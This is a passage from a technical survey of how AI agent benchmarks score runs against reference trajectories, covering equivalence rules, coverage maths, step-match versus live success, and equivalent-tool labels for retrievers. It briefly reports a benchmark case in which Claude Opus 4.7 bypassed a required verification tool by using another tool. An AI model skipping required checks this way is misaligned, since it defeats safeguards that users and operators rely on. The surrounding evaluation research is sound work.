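where $\text{ED}$ is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into the other. On τ²-Bench, with five models, the judge called 95% of 1,219 pairs of successful runs equivalent, while their average edit similarity was only 0.74. Most of the differences between successful runs evidently made no difference to the outcome.

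But the judge also called 22% of the 1,029 pairs with one successful and one failed run equivalent. If it had scored those failed runs against the successful ones, it would have passed roughly one in five. Some of the failed runs may have been valid, since the benchmark's checks sometimes fail valid runs. The rule was also still too strict for some successes. On the airline tasks, the judge called 13% of the successful pairs different, either because it erred or because both outcomes were acceptable.

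Edit similarity has a more basic weakness, which is that it can give a valid run and an invalid run the same score. If we count only tool calls, the free/busy run is two edits away from the Ana-first run, and so is the blind run, which books without checking anybody. Both therefore have a similarity of 1/3, so no pass mark can accept the valid free/busy run and reject the invalid blind run.

### Comparing what the steps are for

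*Canonical Procedural Actions* (Li, Li and Cheng, 2026) works at a level between the individual call and the outcome, labelling each part of a run by its procedural function, such as finding a customer's account or presenting the available product variants. Whether two actions are the same depends on their immediate goal, main output, change of state and preconditions, and never on the name of the tool. One action may consist of several calls, and one message to the customer may contain several actions.

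They built the list of functions from recorded runs of a retail customer-service agent. Four separate language-model sessions first proposed labels freely for 32 runs, producing 98 candidate names. The team merged, split or rejected the candidates, then revised the list through four more batches of 32 runs until it had 24 entries. With the list fixed, two isolated sessions of a language model labelled another 32 runs. They produced 499 and 491 records, of which 486 matched in both position and label, so the agreement was

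$$\frac{2 \times 486}{499 + 491} = 0.982.$$

A single stream of annotation then covered 244 more runs and yielded 4,058 records.

Li, Li and Cheng themselves explain that the agreement is less impressive than it looks. No human labelled any of these runs, so both sessions may share the same misreadings. When a match also required the same cited evidence, agreement fell to 0.798. The sessions disagreed only on messages. They agreed on every tool call, but a simple table mapping tool names to labels reproduced those labels almost perfectly.

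The 18 unmatched records show where the boundaries are still uncertain. In one message, an agent explained the limits on changing a product's type while asking for details. One session labelled this as a ruling on whether the change was allowed, and the other as a refusal. In another message, the agent named the original payment method while confirming a cancellation. One session counted this as a separate action of filling in a value, and the other as part of the confirmation. The sessions' labels also differed on which of two messages was the one where the agent first worked out a price difference.

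Coarser labels do not settle such disputes. Merging the 24 labels into eight families raised agreement to 0.986, but so did merging them all into one label, which distinguishes nothing. Merging labels can never lower this measure when the positions of the actions are held fixed, so high agreement is not evidence that a label groups the right things together.

The danger is clear in one label, which covers asking the customer for a missing value, a choice between options, or permission. The two sessions applied it 72 times each and agreed every time. But the label would be the same whether the agent asked which colour the customer wanted or asked for consent, and a shop's procedures treat these as very different questions. Even the label "execute authorized mutation" does not establish that the customer authorized anything.

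Suppose someone wrote a similar list for office work, with "establish that both people are free" as one function. The four rules would then compare the other room-booking runs with the Ana-first run as follows.

| Rule | Ben-first | Free/busy | Blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sequence with arguments | Different | Different | Different |
| Reordered reads and one-to-one swaps (El Hamraoui and colleagues) | Same | Different | Different |
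| Same net outcome (Bouchard and Chauhan) | Same | Same | Same |
| Same procedural functions (Li, Li and Cheng) | Same | Same | Different |

Only the last rule gives the right answer in every column. It does so because the person writing the list already knew that the check mattered.

### Four hard cases

The blind run is one case where policy requires a check before a write. In its instructions for reviewing tool sequences, *A Matter of TASTE* classifies a write to an existing record as a critical error if policy requires verification and the agent has not read that record first. The order matters because a check made after a cancellation cannot prevent it.

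An agent can also skip the same check by substituting another tool. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act, describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.7 used another tool to bypass a required verification tool. The benchmark separates verification tools from ordinary look-ups, but neither changes the environment, so a rule that only distinguishes reads from writes would treat them as the same.

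Scoring can also be too strict. AgentPex gave 85 out of 100 to an airline run that had earned full marks on τ²-Bench, partly because the agent had not re-read the reservation after cancelling it. Re-reading is prudent because a cancellation can fail silently, but the step came from a plan that AgentPex had predicted, so the deduction is fair only if the airline's policy requires it.

Runs built from equivalent tools aren't always equivalent, which matters for any automatic search for equivalent tools. Suppose an agent can log in to either of two shopping sites and then look up a price there, and each login token works on only one site. Treating the two login tools as interchangeable, and the two look-up tools as well, gives four combinations, of which two fail because the token belongs to the wrong site. With four calls after the login, there are $2^5 = 32$ combinations, and still only two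 work.

*CIPO* (2026), a method for training models to choose between coarse and fine-grained tools, uses a judge that matches tool names flexibly and overlooks tool errors if the tool and its arguments were reasonable. That is fair when a simulator causes the errors, but such a lenient judge could easily miss an error the agent caused by using a token for the wrong site.

A run that reaches the same state at ten times the cost is still a valid solution if the task sets no budget, and a benchmark can record its cost separately. *EnvFactory* subtracts a length penalty from its training reward, which is reasonable for teaching economy. Using that reward to judge validity would make it hard to tell a wasteful success from a partial failure. The number of calls is also only a rough measure of cost, since one paid search may cost more than ten free look-ups.

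Last, some reads expose private data. *StateForge* requires reads to leave the state unchanged, as is usual, and by that standard opening a colleague's medical file is a read like any other, even though it changes who knows the contents. Bouchard and Chauhan's judge disregards extra reads only if they are harmless, but its instructions do not define harm.

In the room-booking task, this consideration counts against the reference, which is the Ana-first run. That run opens two full calendars, which may list medical appointments, while the free/busy run reveals only whether each person is available. If the office has a rule against opening colleagues' calendars unnecessarily, the reference run breaks it, and an agent that copies that run gets full marks.

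### Strict and loose rules

Supporters of strict rules can point out that anyone can apply them and get the same result. *M^3-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that work with images as well as text, matches calls by a fixed procedure instead of using an LLM judge, so that its makers can inspect every match. The procedure ignores the order of calls within a step, so a rule can be predictable without requiring an exact copy. The errors from strict rules also tend to be valid runs marked as failures, which are easier to find than wrongly passed runs because developers are more likely to check the failures.

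Strict matching rules favour agents that work like whoever produced the reference. Looser rules reduce that bias but make it easier for an agent to pass by luck. *AuditKIT* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating models and agents, lets a reference list several valid routes and scores each run against the one it fits best. It warns that these scores are optimistic, because the program chooses the route after seeing the run.

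Training results give some evidence that checking only the calls or only the final state is not enough. *EnvFactory* rewards an agent partly for matching the reference calls and partly for reaching the right state. Of the weightings it tested, an equal split gave the highest peak accuracy on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, 41.38%, and using either part alone did worse. However, this is evidence about what helps a model learn, not about which runs are valid.

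A benchmark can be stricter about some parts of a run than others. Microsoft's Thinkingbox benchmark, described in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), requires no fixed sequence of reads and writes and lets the agent ask the user additional questions, but its checks reject runs that bypass an identity requirement or disclose a partner's confidential information. For open-ended tasks, it seems better to enforce the checks and prohibitions that the task states and let the agent choose the order, the tools and the number of calls. The benchmark's makers must then write those requirements down.

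## How missing valid paths change scores and rankings

Whatever equivalence rule a benchmark uses, some valid runs will usually fall outside its reference set. If the benchmark rejects the same share of every agent's valid runs, the scores drop but the ranking generally stays the same. If it rejects a larger share for some agents than for others, a worse agent can rank above a better one.

### From true success to observed score

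Let $s$ be an agent's true success rate, the probability that it produces a valid run. A valid run matches the reference set with probability $c$, the agent's coverage. A failed run can match too, and $f$ is the probability that it does. Every run is either valid or failed, so the share of runs that match is

$$m = s\,c + (1-s)\,f.$$

The first term is the share of valid runs that the benchmark accepts, and the second is the share of wrongly passed runs. The wrongly failed runs, $s(1-c)$, add nothing to the score.

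Suppose that no failed run ever matches, so $f=0$. Agent A solves 80% of the tasks with a coverage of 0.60, and agent B solves 65% with a coverage of 0.85. Then

$$m_A = 0.80 \times 0.60 = 0.48, \qquad m_B = 0.65 \times 0.85 \approx 0.55.$$

Out of 100 tasks, A solves 80 and gets credit for 48, while B solves 65 and gets credit for 55. A solves 15 more tasks than B but scores 7 points lower.

If both agents had a coverage of 0.60, they would score 0.48 and 0.39. In general, equal coverage gives $m_A - m_B = c\,(s_A - s_B)$, so the gap shrinks but the agents stay in the same order. A shared $f$ doesn't change the order either, provided that valid runs match more often than failed ones. But a smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance. If each agent attempts its own random sample of tasks, detecting the 9-point gap with the same confidence takes about three and a half times as many tasks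 as detecting the original 15-point gap.

With unequal coverage and $f=0$, A stays ahead only if

$$\frac{c_A}{c_B} > \frac{s_B}{s_A}.$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.81, so A would need a coverage of at least 0.69 to keep its lead over B. When two agents are closer in true ability, a smaller difference in coverage can reverse their ranking. For agents that solve 80% and 78% of tasks, a relative difference in coverage of about 2.5% is enough.

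Wrongly passed runs tend to help the weaker agent, because it has more failed runs that could match. If one failed run in five matches for both A and B, A's score rises to 0.52 and B's to 0.62, so B's lead grows to 10 points. Failed runs can match easily. For example, a run that reads both calendars and then books the wrong day uses exactly the right tools. For single clicks, *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* includes a secondary measure, looser than its main one, that accepts clicks within 14% of the screen's width from the annotated point. On a crowded screen, that distance could reach a neighbouring button.

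Average coverage can also differ between agents because they solve different tasks. Suppose half the tasks in a benchmark have one route and the other half have two, and coverage is 1 on the one-route tasks and 0.5 on the two-route tasks for every agent. Agent A solves 50% of the one-route tasks and 90% of the two-route tasks, or 70% overall. Agent B solves 80% of the one-route tasks and 50% of the two-route tasks, or 65% overall. Agent A scores 47.5% and Agent B scores 52.5%, so their order reverses even though both have the same coverage on each task.

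### An invalid run can outscore a valid one

Many benchmarks give partial credit for overlap with the reference instead of a simple pass or fail. A common measure is F1, which combines precision and recall. For sets of tools, precision is the share of the agent's distinct tools that are in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference tools that the agent used. F1 is their harmonic mean:

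$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

In the room-booking task, the reference is the Ana-first run, which uses two distinct tools, the calendar reader and the booking tool. The four runs score as follows.

| Run | Distinct tools | Precision | Recall | F1 | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana-first | Calendar reader, booking tool | 2/2 | 2/2 | 1 | Yes |
| Ben-first | Calendar reader, booking tool | 2/2 | 2/2 | 1 | Yes |
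| Free/busy | Free/busy tool, booking tool | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Yes |
| Blind | Booking tool | 1/1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | No |

The blind run, which books the room without checking whether anyone is free, scores higher than the free/busy run, which properly checks both people's availability. Both runs lack the calendar reader, so both have a recall of 1/2. The free/busy run also uses a tool that isn't in the reference, which lowers its precision. The blind run has perfect precision because its only tool is in the reference.

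The same problem occurs with larger references. If the reference has $n$ tools, an agent that replaces $k$ of them with equivalents scores $(n-k)/n$, while an agent that leaves out the same $k$ scores $2(n-k)/(2n-k)$, which is higher whenever some but not all of the tools are missing. With five tools, replacing one scores 0.80 and omitting it scores 0.89. As with edit similarity, no pass mark can accept the replacement and reject the omission.

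Suppose the pass mark for the room-booking task is 0.6. An agent that always uses the free/busy tool has $s=1$ and $c=0$, so it scores 0. An agent that always books blindly has $s=0$ and $f=1$, so it scores 1.

### Small gaps compound along a run

When a benchmark requires the whole path to match, a little freedom at each step adds up quickly. Suppose a task has five steps with two equally good actions at each, and the reference contains one of the two. An agent that never makes a mistake and chooses evenly matches the whole path with probability

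$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = \tfrac{1}{32} \approx 3.1\%.$$

An agent that has an 80% chance of taking the recorded action at each step, and otherwise makes a fatal mistake, succeeds in only 33% of runs. But all its successful runs match the recorded one, so it scores more than ten times as high as the flawless agent.

Assuming two good actions per step is conservative for phone tasks. In *MobiBench* (Im, Jo and colleagues, 2025), annotators marked the valid actions at each step of 508 tasks on 66 apps and found an average of 2.95. An agent that chose evenly among three valid actions would miss the recorded one about two-thirds of the time. Real agents often share the recorder's preference for the obvious button, so they would miss it less often. Im and colleagues report that scoring against a single path understated results by at most 16.09 percentage points.

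*BacktrackAgent* (2025), which adds error detection to screen-operating agents, presents three example runs that all complete their tasks. Seven of their ten steps match the reference if only the location of each action counts. At most one of the three runs matches the reference at every step, and none does if the text must also match.

Whole-path scores can also rise sharply when the matching rule is slightly relaxed. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 90 tasks from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded website tasks. FLAN-T5-XL, a small model by today's standards, matched the full recording on 4.4% of the tasks. Allowing one mismatched step per task raised this to 24.4%. Some of those mismatches were presumably real mistakes, so the 20-point difference doesn't measure how many runs were wrongly failed.

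*UItron* (2025), which tests a screen-operating agent both offline and live, observes that any failed step fails the whole task offline, whereas the agent can recover from a mistake in a live environment. If it recovers and completes the task properly, the run belongs to the valid set $V(t)$, and marking that run as failed lowers the agent's coverage, just as failing a different valid route does. *A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2025) adds that agents often need exploratory steps, and that human reviewers often give higher scores than path comparison does.

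### Why it helps to resemble the source

An agent has high coverage if, among several good options, it tends to pick the one that the recorded person or model picked. Training on recordings from the same source teaches this tendency along with real skill. An agent built on the model that produced the reference runs may have it without such training. In tool search, training on a benchmark's own labels can make gains look larger than they are.

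Zheng and colleagues found a clear reversal in rankings. They fine-tuned FLAN-T5-XL on Mind2Web's training recordings and compared it with GPT-4 and GPT-4V, which had no such training. They then ran the agents on live websites, where a person judged whether each task was complete.

| Agent | Whole path matched the recording | Completed the live task |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XL, fine-tuned on Mind2Web | 4 of 90 | 8 of 90 |
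| GPT-4 | 1 of 90 | 12 of 90 |
| GPT-4V, choosing from a list of page elements | 3 of 90 | 34 of 90 |

The fine-tuned model came first offline and last on the live sites. The gap between its 8 live successes and the 12 of another model could easily be chance, but the gap to 34 could not. Zheng and colleagues attribute the discrepancy largely to tasks having several viable plans when the recording captures only one. Their figures don't separate this effect from that of live agents being free to correct mistakes.

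FLAN-T5-XL's advantage in step match also shrank as the websites became less familiar. On new tasks from websites in the training data, it matched 53.5% of steps, compared with 40.2% for GPT-4V. On websites from domains it had never seen, the figures were 38.9% and 36.8%. One would expect this if the model had picked up habits specific to the recordings, though it had also learned how those websites work, which is a real skill.

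Yang and colleagues report a more recent reversal, in which choosing between two agents by how many recorded steps they matched would have picked the one that did worse on live tasks. They trained their GUI-Libra models on recorded steps that came mostly from phones, including recordings from AndroidControl, and tested them on a cleaned sample of AndroidControl. GUI-Libra-7B matched 59.3% of the recorded steps, while GPT-5-mini, paired with a separate model for locating controls, matched 52.8%. On 115 live tasks in AndroidWorld, which checks the final state of an Android phone, GPT-5-mini completed 47 and GUI-Libra-7B completed 34. The AndroidControl sample has only 398 steps, however, and GPT-5-mini may have completed more live tasks simply because it recovers better from errors.

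*Guides That Cause Actions* (2026) reports that its fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models, the largest with 9 billion parameters, beat GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on every offline metric. Those three larger models had no examples from the benchmark. The result shows how well the training taught the small models to reproduce the recorded actions, but it is poor evidence that they would complete more tasks on live websites than the larger ones.

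### What a next-action match can guarantee

Yang and colleagues give the fullest formal account of when step match helps predict live success. They call step match a partially verifiable signal because an action that doesn't match the recording may still be valid. An action that does match may also be wrong if the recording is wrong. They report that roughly 20% of AndroidControl's labels had errors in the action type or coordinates, and they kept 398 of 500 sampled steps after filtering.

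The offline score is the average probability that the agent takes the recorded action $\tilde a(s)$ in the recorded states:

$$M_{\text{off}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\mu}\big[\pi(\tilde a(s)\mid s)\big].$$

Here $d_\mu$ is the distribution of states in the recordings. Live success, $J(\pi)$, is the probability that the agent completes a task within $H$ steps. Two further quantities connect them. The first, $\bar\eta_\pi$, is the average probability that the agent takes a valid action other than the recorded one. The second, $C(\pi)$, measures how far the agent strays from the recordings. It is the largest factor by which the agent, at any step, is more likely to be in a given state than $d_\mu$ implies. The theorem is

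$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; 1 - H \cdot C(\pi)\cdot\big(1 - M_{\text{off}}(\pi) - \bar\eta_\pi\big).$$

The proof adds up the risk of an invalid action at each step. Every action is either the recorded one, another valid one or invalid, so the average probability of an invalid action in the recorded states is $1 - M_{\text{off}}(\pi) - \bar\eta_\pi$. The agent visits any state at most $C(\pi)$ times as often as it appears in the recordings, so its risk at each step is at most $C(\pi)$ times that average. The probability of at least one invalid action in $H$ steps can't exceed the sum of the $H$ risks. If an episode can fail only through an invalid action, the probability of failure can't exceed this sum either.

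Step match supplies only $M_{\text{off}}(\pi)$ and leaves both $C(\pi)$ and $\bar\eta_\pi$ unknown.

One of the theorem's two assumptions is that every failed episode contains an invalid action. This can be false when an agent takes a longer valid route and runs out of steps, since live benchmarks limit the number of steps (20 in the team's AndroidWorld tests).

The other assumption is that the agent reaches only states that appear in the recordings. This is a severe restriction for agents that solve a task differently. In the room-booking task, an agent that queries free/busy sees a result that never appears in the Ana-first recording. A keyboard shortcut that opens the same window as the recorded menu is less of a problem, because the agent rejoins the recorded path. But Yang and colleagues allow the state to include the agent's history, in which case even the shortcut can lead to a state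 that the recording lacks.

The bound is also loose. Consider a ten-step task where every step has its own screen. Each screen makes up a tenth of $d_\mu$, which pools the states from all steps. Even an agent that stays on the recorded path has $C(\pi) = 10$, because it is certain to see each screen at the corresponding step. If this agent acts invalidly 1% of the time, the theorem guarantees only a success rate of at least $1 - 10\times10\times0.01 = 0$. Adding the ten 1% risks directly would guarantee at least 90%. The theorem is more useful for identifying what can go wrong with step match than for predicting an agent's success rate.

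Yang and colleagues illustrate one of these problems with the three-action decision described earlier. The first two rows below use their numbers. The other two show that even an agent that never fails can rank below another agent.

| Agent | Recorded action | Unrecorded valid action | Invalid action | Step match | True success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
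| Policy 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Even chooser | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Recorded or wrong | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Policy 2 has twice the step match of policy 1 but succeeds far less often. In the score formula, coverage is 2/9 for policy 1 and 4/5 for policy 2. The two policies could also be one model before and after training. If training rewards only the recorded action, the model can improve its score by abandoning a good alternative, even as it makes more mistakes.

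### How well offline scores track live success

Yang and colleagues saved versions of their 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models during reinforcement learning and scored each version on AndroidControl steps and on live AndroidWorld tasks. The correlation between the two scores was 0.76.

Some of the training runs included a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its starting point. The starting model had already been trained on recordings, so the penalty should limit changes in both $C(\pi)$ and $\bar\eta_\pi$. The correlation was 0.89 with the penalty and 0.63 without it. The rank correlation, which uses only the order of the scores, was 0.83 with the penalty and 0.53 without it.

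The difference between 0.89 and 0.63 is in the direction expected from the theory, but it could be chance, because the reported p-values correspond to only about 14 saved versions in each group. All the versions also come from closely related models that learned from the same recordings. The penalty keeps the agents similar enough that their coverage probably varies little, but it doesn't make step match a better test of an arbitrary agent.

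Ranking unrelated agents is a harder test for step match. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* compares six models' average step match on five offline benchmarks with their success rates in AndroidWorld. The rank correlation is 0.66, and step match puts 11 of the 15 pairs in the right order. Two of the four mistakes hardly matter, because the models are within about one point of each other in AndroidWorld. But step match also ranks Qwen2.5-VL-3B above Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, 56.68% to 54.52%, although their AndroidWorld success rates are 13.0% and 52.0%.

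The history that models receive may cause part of the problem. In ordinary step match, a model receives a history rebuilt from the recording, without its own earlier reasoning. The same paper also tests a semi-online version, which adds the model's own action and reasoning to the history when the action matches the recording, and adds the recorded step when it doesn't. With this version, the rank correlation with live success rises to 0.77. However, the paper gives two different semi-online scores for Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, 57.66% and 54.84%, and only the higher one puts it ahead of Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Semi-online scoring also still marks a valid action as wrong if it isn't in the recording.

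Models that reason before acting may be at a particular disadvantage. In the same experiments, they spread their choices over more distinct actions than their non-reasoning counterparts. They matched the recording less often with one attempt, but more often when any of eight attempts could count. Yang and colleagues report a similar reversal between two models on AndroidControl, where Qwen2.5-VL-72B trails GUI-Libra-8B by 7.8 points with one attempt but leads by 2.3 points with four. Evidently, the recorded action is often among the larger model's likely choices but is not its most likely one. Neither experiment establishes how often the models' other choices are valid.

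### When cheap and repeatable is good enough

The argument for step match is practical, since live runs are costly and hard to repeat. *Guides That Cause Actions* points out that live websites and the models that judge the runs both change over time, so the same version of an agent rarely gets the same live score twice. Im and colleagues add that someone has to write a success check for each live task, and that an app update can break the check without anyone noticing. On this view, step match can score every agent too low and still rank them well enough.

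Live scores can also be unreliable, because they can change a lot with the choice of LLM judge. When Yang and colleagues tested agents on live websites, one judge passed 19.3% of GUI-Libra-8B's runs and another passed 36.7%. The judges also ranked GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 differently. The live results in the comparisons above are therefore imperfect measures of true success, though AndroidWorld avoids judge disagreement by checking the phone's state with fixed rules.

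But repeating a test removes only random error. If agents A and B took the original test a thousand times, their average scores would still be close to 0.48 and 0.55, so they would still be ranked in the wrong order. Whether step match is good enough to rank agents depends mainly on how much coverage differs between them.

Successful runs are safest to use as reference labels for steps with only one valid action. Finding a named button on a screen comes close, since there is one target and no sequence of steps in which errors can build up. When Yang and colleagues trained models only to locate controls, scores on two separate test sets had a correlation of about 0.98 when training used no KL penalty. Both test sets were static, so the result shows that they measure one skill consistently, but not that the models succeed on live tasks.

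A benchmark can also reduce the number of valid actions by describing the step it wants. AndroidControl has high-level instructions, which give only the overall task, and low-level instructions, which describe the next step. GUI-Libra-8B matches 64.3% of steps with high-level instructions and 88.9% with low-level ones. In *Guides That Cause Actions*, forcing the model to begin with a sentence describing the recorded step raised its accuracy from 42.2% to 68.4%. These increases come partly from removing planning mistakes and partly from telling the model which of several valid actions the recorder chose. Step match therefore works well for testing whether an agent can carry out a described action, but is much less reliable for testing whether it can decide what to do.

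Comparing versions of the same agent is also fairly safe if the changes, such as a faster way of running the same model, are small and unlikely to affect which valid actions it chooses. It becomes risky after training that rewards matches, because this can raise coverage without raising success. Comparing a specialist trained on similar recordings with a general-purpose model is even riskier.

The format can stay easy to run without relying on a single recorded action. Im and colleagues keep the stored screens but accept several labelled actions at each step, and they report 94.72% agreement with human evaluators.

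For a benchmark that does use a single action, the score formula gives a simple test of whether a lead is large enough. Suppose failed actions never match and every agent's coverage lies between $c_{\min}$ and $c_{\max}$. A higher score for A then proves that A is better than B only if

$$\frac{m_A}{m_B} > \frac{c_{\max}}{c_{\min}}.$$

GUI-Libra-7B's step match is 1.12 times that of GPT-5-mini. If its coverage is also 1.12 times GPT-5-mini's, the two agents choose valid actions equally often, and GUI-Libra-7B leads only because its valid actions more often match those of the people in the recordings.

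## Adding equivalent tools to the labels

If the makers of the room-booking benchmark knew that a free/busy query can replace reading someone's calendar, they could add the free/busy tool to the label and stop failing agents that use it. Researchers have developed this fix furthest in tool retrieval, the task of finding the few tools an agent needs in a library too large for the model to read.

### One labelled combination per request

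A tool retriever compares the user's request with the documentation of every tool in the library and returns a ranked list. The agent sees only the top of that list. *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy* introduces ToolRet, a retriever test that merges more than 30 existing datasets. It has 7,615 requests, each labelled with the tools the retriever should find, and a library of 43,215 tools.

Many of those tools do the same job. One request is for historical events on a particular date, and its label is the tool `QueryHistoryToday`. *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated* points out that four other tools in the library would work just as well. A retriever that ranks one of them first but leaves `QueryHistoryToday` out of its top ten scores zero.

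These labels come mostly from tool-first synthesis, but a logged run can yield the same kind of label. *LIBRA* (2026), a method for building libraries of executable tools, takes benchmarks that list an ordered sequence of calls and uses the distinct tools in each sequence as the label. For the Ana-first run, the label would be the calendar reader and the booking tool. Labels made this way can also omit equivalent tools, and the same methods for finding equivalents and scoring against them apply. These methods don't extend to the order of the calls, their arguments or whether the agent made a required check, because a set of tools doesn't record any of these.

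A synthesised label is also weaker evidence than a successful run, because the request may never have been completed with the labelled tools. For *STUN-Bench* (Chakraborty, Trieu and Gupta, 2026), which tests retrieval of tools that nobody has used before, two outside annotators checked 50 labels that originated in ToolBench. They found one labelled tool that could not fulfil the request and another 23 labels that were incomplete, either because the request needed more than the labelled tool could do or because there was an equally good or better alternative.

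The usual score for a retriever is NDCG@10 (normalized discounted cumulative gain), which rewards it for placing labelled tools near the top of its first ten results. Let $\text{rel}_i$ be 1 if the tool at rank $i$ is in the label and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{DCG@10}=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{\text{rel}_i}{\log_2(i+1)},$$

and NDCG@10 is this sum divided by the largest value that any ranking could achieve. Suppose a retriever answers the room-booking request with the free/busy tool first and the booking tool second, and the calendar reader doesn't make the top ten. Against the Ana-first label, only the booking tool counts, so the score is $0.63/1.63\approx0.39$. Against a label consisting of the free/busy and booking tools, the same list scores 1.

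### How TooLEX finds equivalents

*Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated* introduces TooLEX, an automated three-stage method for adding the missing combinations. The paper applies it to Tool-DE, which uses ToolRet's requests but documents the tools more fully.

1. **Splitting the request.** DeepSeek-V3.2 reads the request and the documentation of the labelled tools and writes one sub-request for each tool. A sub-request describes an operation and what it acts on, without naming the tool. The room-booking request might become "check whether a person is free at a given time" and "book a meeting room".
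2. **Finding and checking candidates.** For each sub-request, the retriever Qwen3-Embedding-4B proposes 20 tools. GPT-4o-mini then compares each one with the labelled tool. It accepts a candidate only if the candidate performs the same core operation and its output covers what the sub-request needs. If unsure, it should answer no.
3. **Assembling combinations.** The program forms every combination with one accepted tool per sub-request and ranks them. Claude Sonnet 5 then checks whether each combination covers the whole request and whether its tools can work together.

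The last check is meant to catch the kind of mismatch described earlier, where a login token from one shop does not work at another. The main text requires such tools to come from the same platform. But the prompt printed in the appendix tells the model to assume that tokens and identifiers pass between tools, and adds "you do not need to verify that explicitly". If the team used that prompt as printed, it is unclear what would stop a combination that logs in to one shop and looks up prices at another.

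The method also looks only for one-to-one replacements. It can't find a single tool that both checks availability and books the room, or a pair of tools that together replace one. Even the free/busy tool could fail the check, because the verifier's instructions require the same type of result as the labelled tool gives, and a calendar reader returns a list of appointments while a free/busy query returns only a status. Whether the tool passes depends largely on the wording of the sub-request, which DeepSeek-V3.2 is instructed to keep close to the labelled tool's documentation.

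Across 7,360 requests, the method wrote 13,506 sub-requests and found at least one equivalent for 67.9% of them. A request ended up with 5.3 valid combinations on average, counting the original. The team calls the resulting benchmark ToolEq. To score a ranked list $L$, the program compares it with each valid combination $C$ separately and keeps the best result:

$$\text{score}(L)=\max_{C\in\hat{\mathcal C}}\ \text{NDCG@10}(L,C).$$

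Keeping the combinations separate is sensible. If the program pooled all the accepted tools into one label, a retriever could get full marks for returning one shop's login tool and another shop's price tool.

### What the wider labels changed

All eight general-purpose retrievers scored higher on ToolEq than on Tool-DE, by 4.6 to 8.5 points of NDCG@10 (on a scale of 0 to 100) and by 6.5 points on average. The increases were generally larger for web services and customised apps, where many providers offer similar functions, than for code.

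The team also tested two retrievers trained on Tool-DE's data, Tool-Embed-0.6B and Tool-Embed-4B. These gained less from the wider labels than the Qwen3-Embedding models of the same size, which weren't trained on that data. As a result, the smaller model's lead fell from 6.4 to 4.5 points and the larger one's from 7.2 to 3.8. On code requests, the larger model went from 2.1 points ahead to 0.3 behind. The team concludes that 30% to 47% of the apparent benefit of training came from learning which of several equivalent tools the benchmark happened to label. FLAN-T5-XL seems to have had the same kind of advantage on Mind2Web.

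The team then repeated the experiment with skills, which are packages of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent can load for a particular kind of task. Using an early version of the SkillRet benchmark, TooLEX found an average of 10.8 valid combinations per request, and adding them to the labels raised every retriever's NDCG@10 by at least 8 points. But most of the advantage of training remained. SkillRet-8B led the untrained Qwen3-Embedding-8B by 24.4 points with the original labels and by 21.0 with the expanded ones. For the 0.6-billion-parameter models, the lead grew slightly, from 3.3 to 3.8 points, so single labels evidently don't always exaggerate the benefit of training.

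A final experiment tested whether agents could use the added tools. On 568 ToolBench tasks, the team gave agents either the annotated tools, tools found by ToolBench's retriever, or equivalent combinations from TooLEX. The TooLEX combinations had the highest pass rate in all six task categories, 3.5 to 6.5 points above the annotated tools. The team takes this as evidence that many equivalents are usable. The result doesn't show how many individual labels are right, because the pass rate can rise even if some substitutions fail.

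### Why a higher score proves little

The best score over a set of references can't fall when the set grows, because the original reference is still there:

$$\max_{C\in\hat{\mathcal C}} \text{NDCG@10}(L,C)\;\ge\;\text{NDCG@10}(L,C^*)\quad\text{whenever } C^*\in\hat{\mathcal C}.$$

The team proves this in an appendix and interprets the difference as credit that was due but not given under the single label. That interpretation is correct only if every added combination is valid, whereas the inequality would hold even if all of them were wrong.

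Wrong labels could raise scores quite a lot, and getting labels right matters more as a benchmark accepts more of them. In Qwen3-Embedding-4B's rankings, a randomly chosen negative (a tool that isn't a valid answer) reached the top ten for 9.2% of requests that had at least one verified equivalent. If someone added four such tools as labels for a one-tool request, and their ranks were independent, at least one would reach the top ten and earn some credit by chance $1-0.908^4\approx32\%$ of the time.

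A change in the gap between two systems is better evidence, because the inequality doesn't determine which system should gain more. If the added labels were random errors, they would be unlikely to help untrained retrievers more than trained ones. But the errors may not be random. All the candidates for ToolEq came from Qwen3-Embedding-4B, which is also the untrained model in the comparison where the lead fell most. An equivalent tool could be added as a label only if this model ranked it in the top 20 for the sub-request. The tools it retrieves, and probably those retrieved by closely related models, were therefore more likely to be counted as correct.

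As a simple check, the table averages the published scores over the three categories of request and shows how far the trained Tool-Embed-4B leads each untrained retriever.

| Untrained retriever | Lead with one label | Lead with wider labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 9.3 | 6.9 | −2.4 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B (proposed the candidates) | 7.2 | 3.8 | −3.4 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 6.3 | 2.8 | −3.4 |
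| gte-Qwen2-1.5B | 9.8 | 9.3 | −0.5 |
| BM25 (keyword search) | 12.7 | 11.7 | −0.9 |
| e5-mistral-7b | 12.9 | 11.7 | −1.2 |
| NV-Embed-v1 | 11.7 | 12.2 | +0.5 |
| GritLM-7B | 20.3 | 20.4 | +0.1 |

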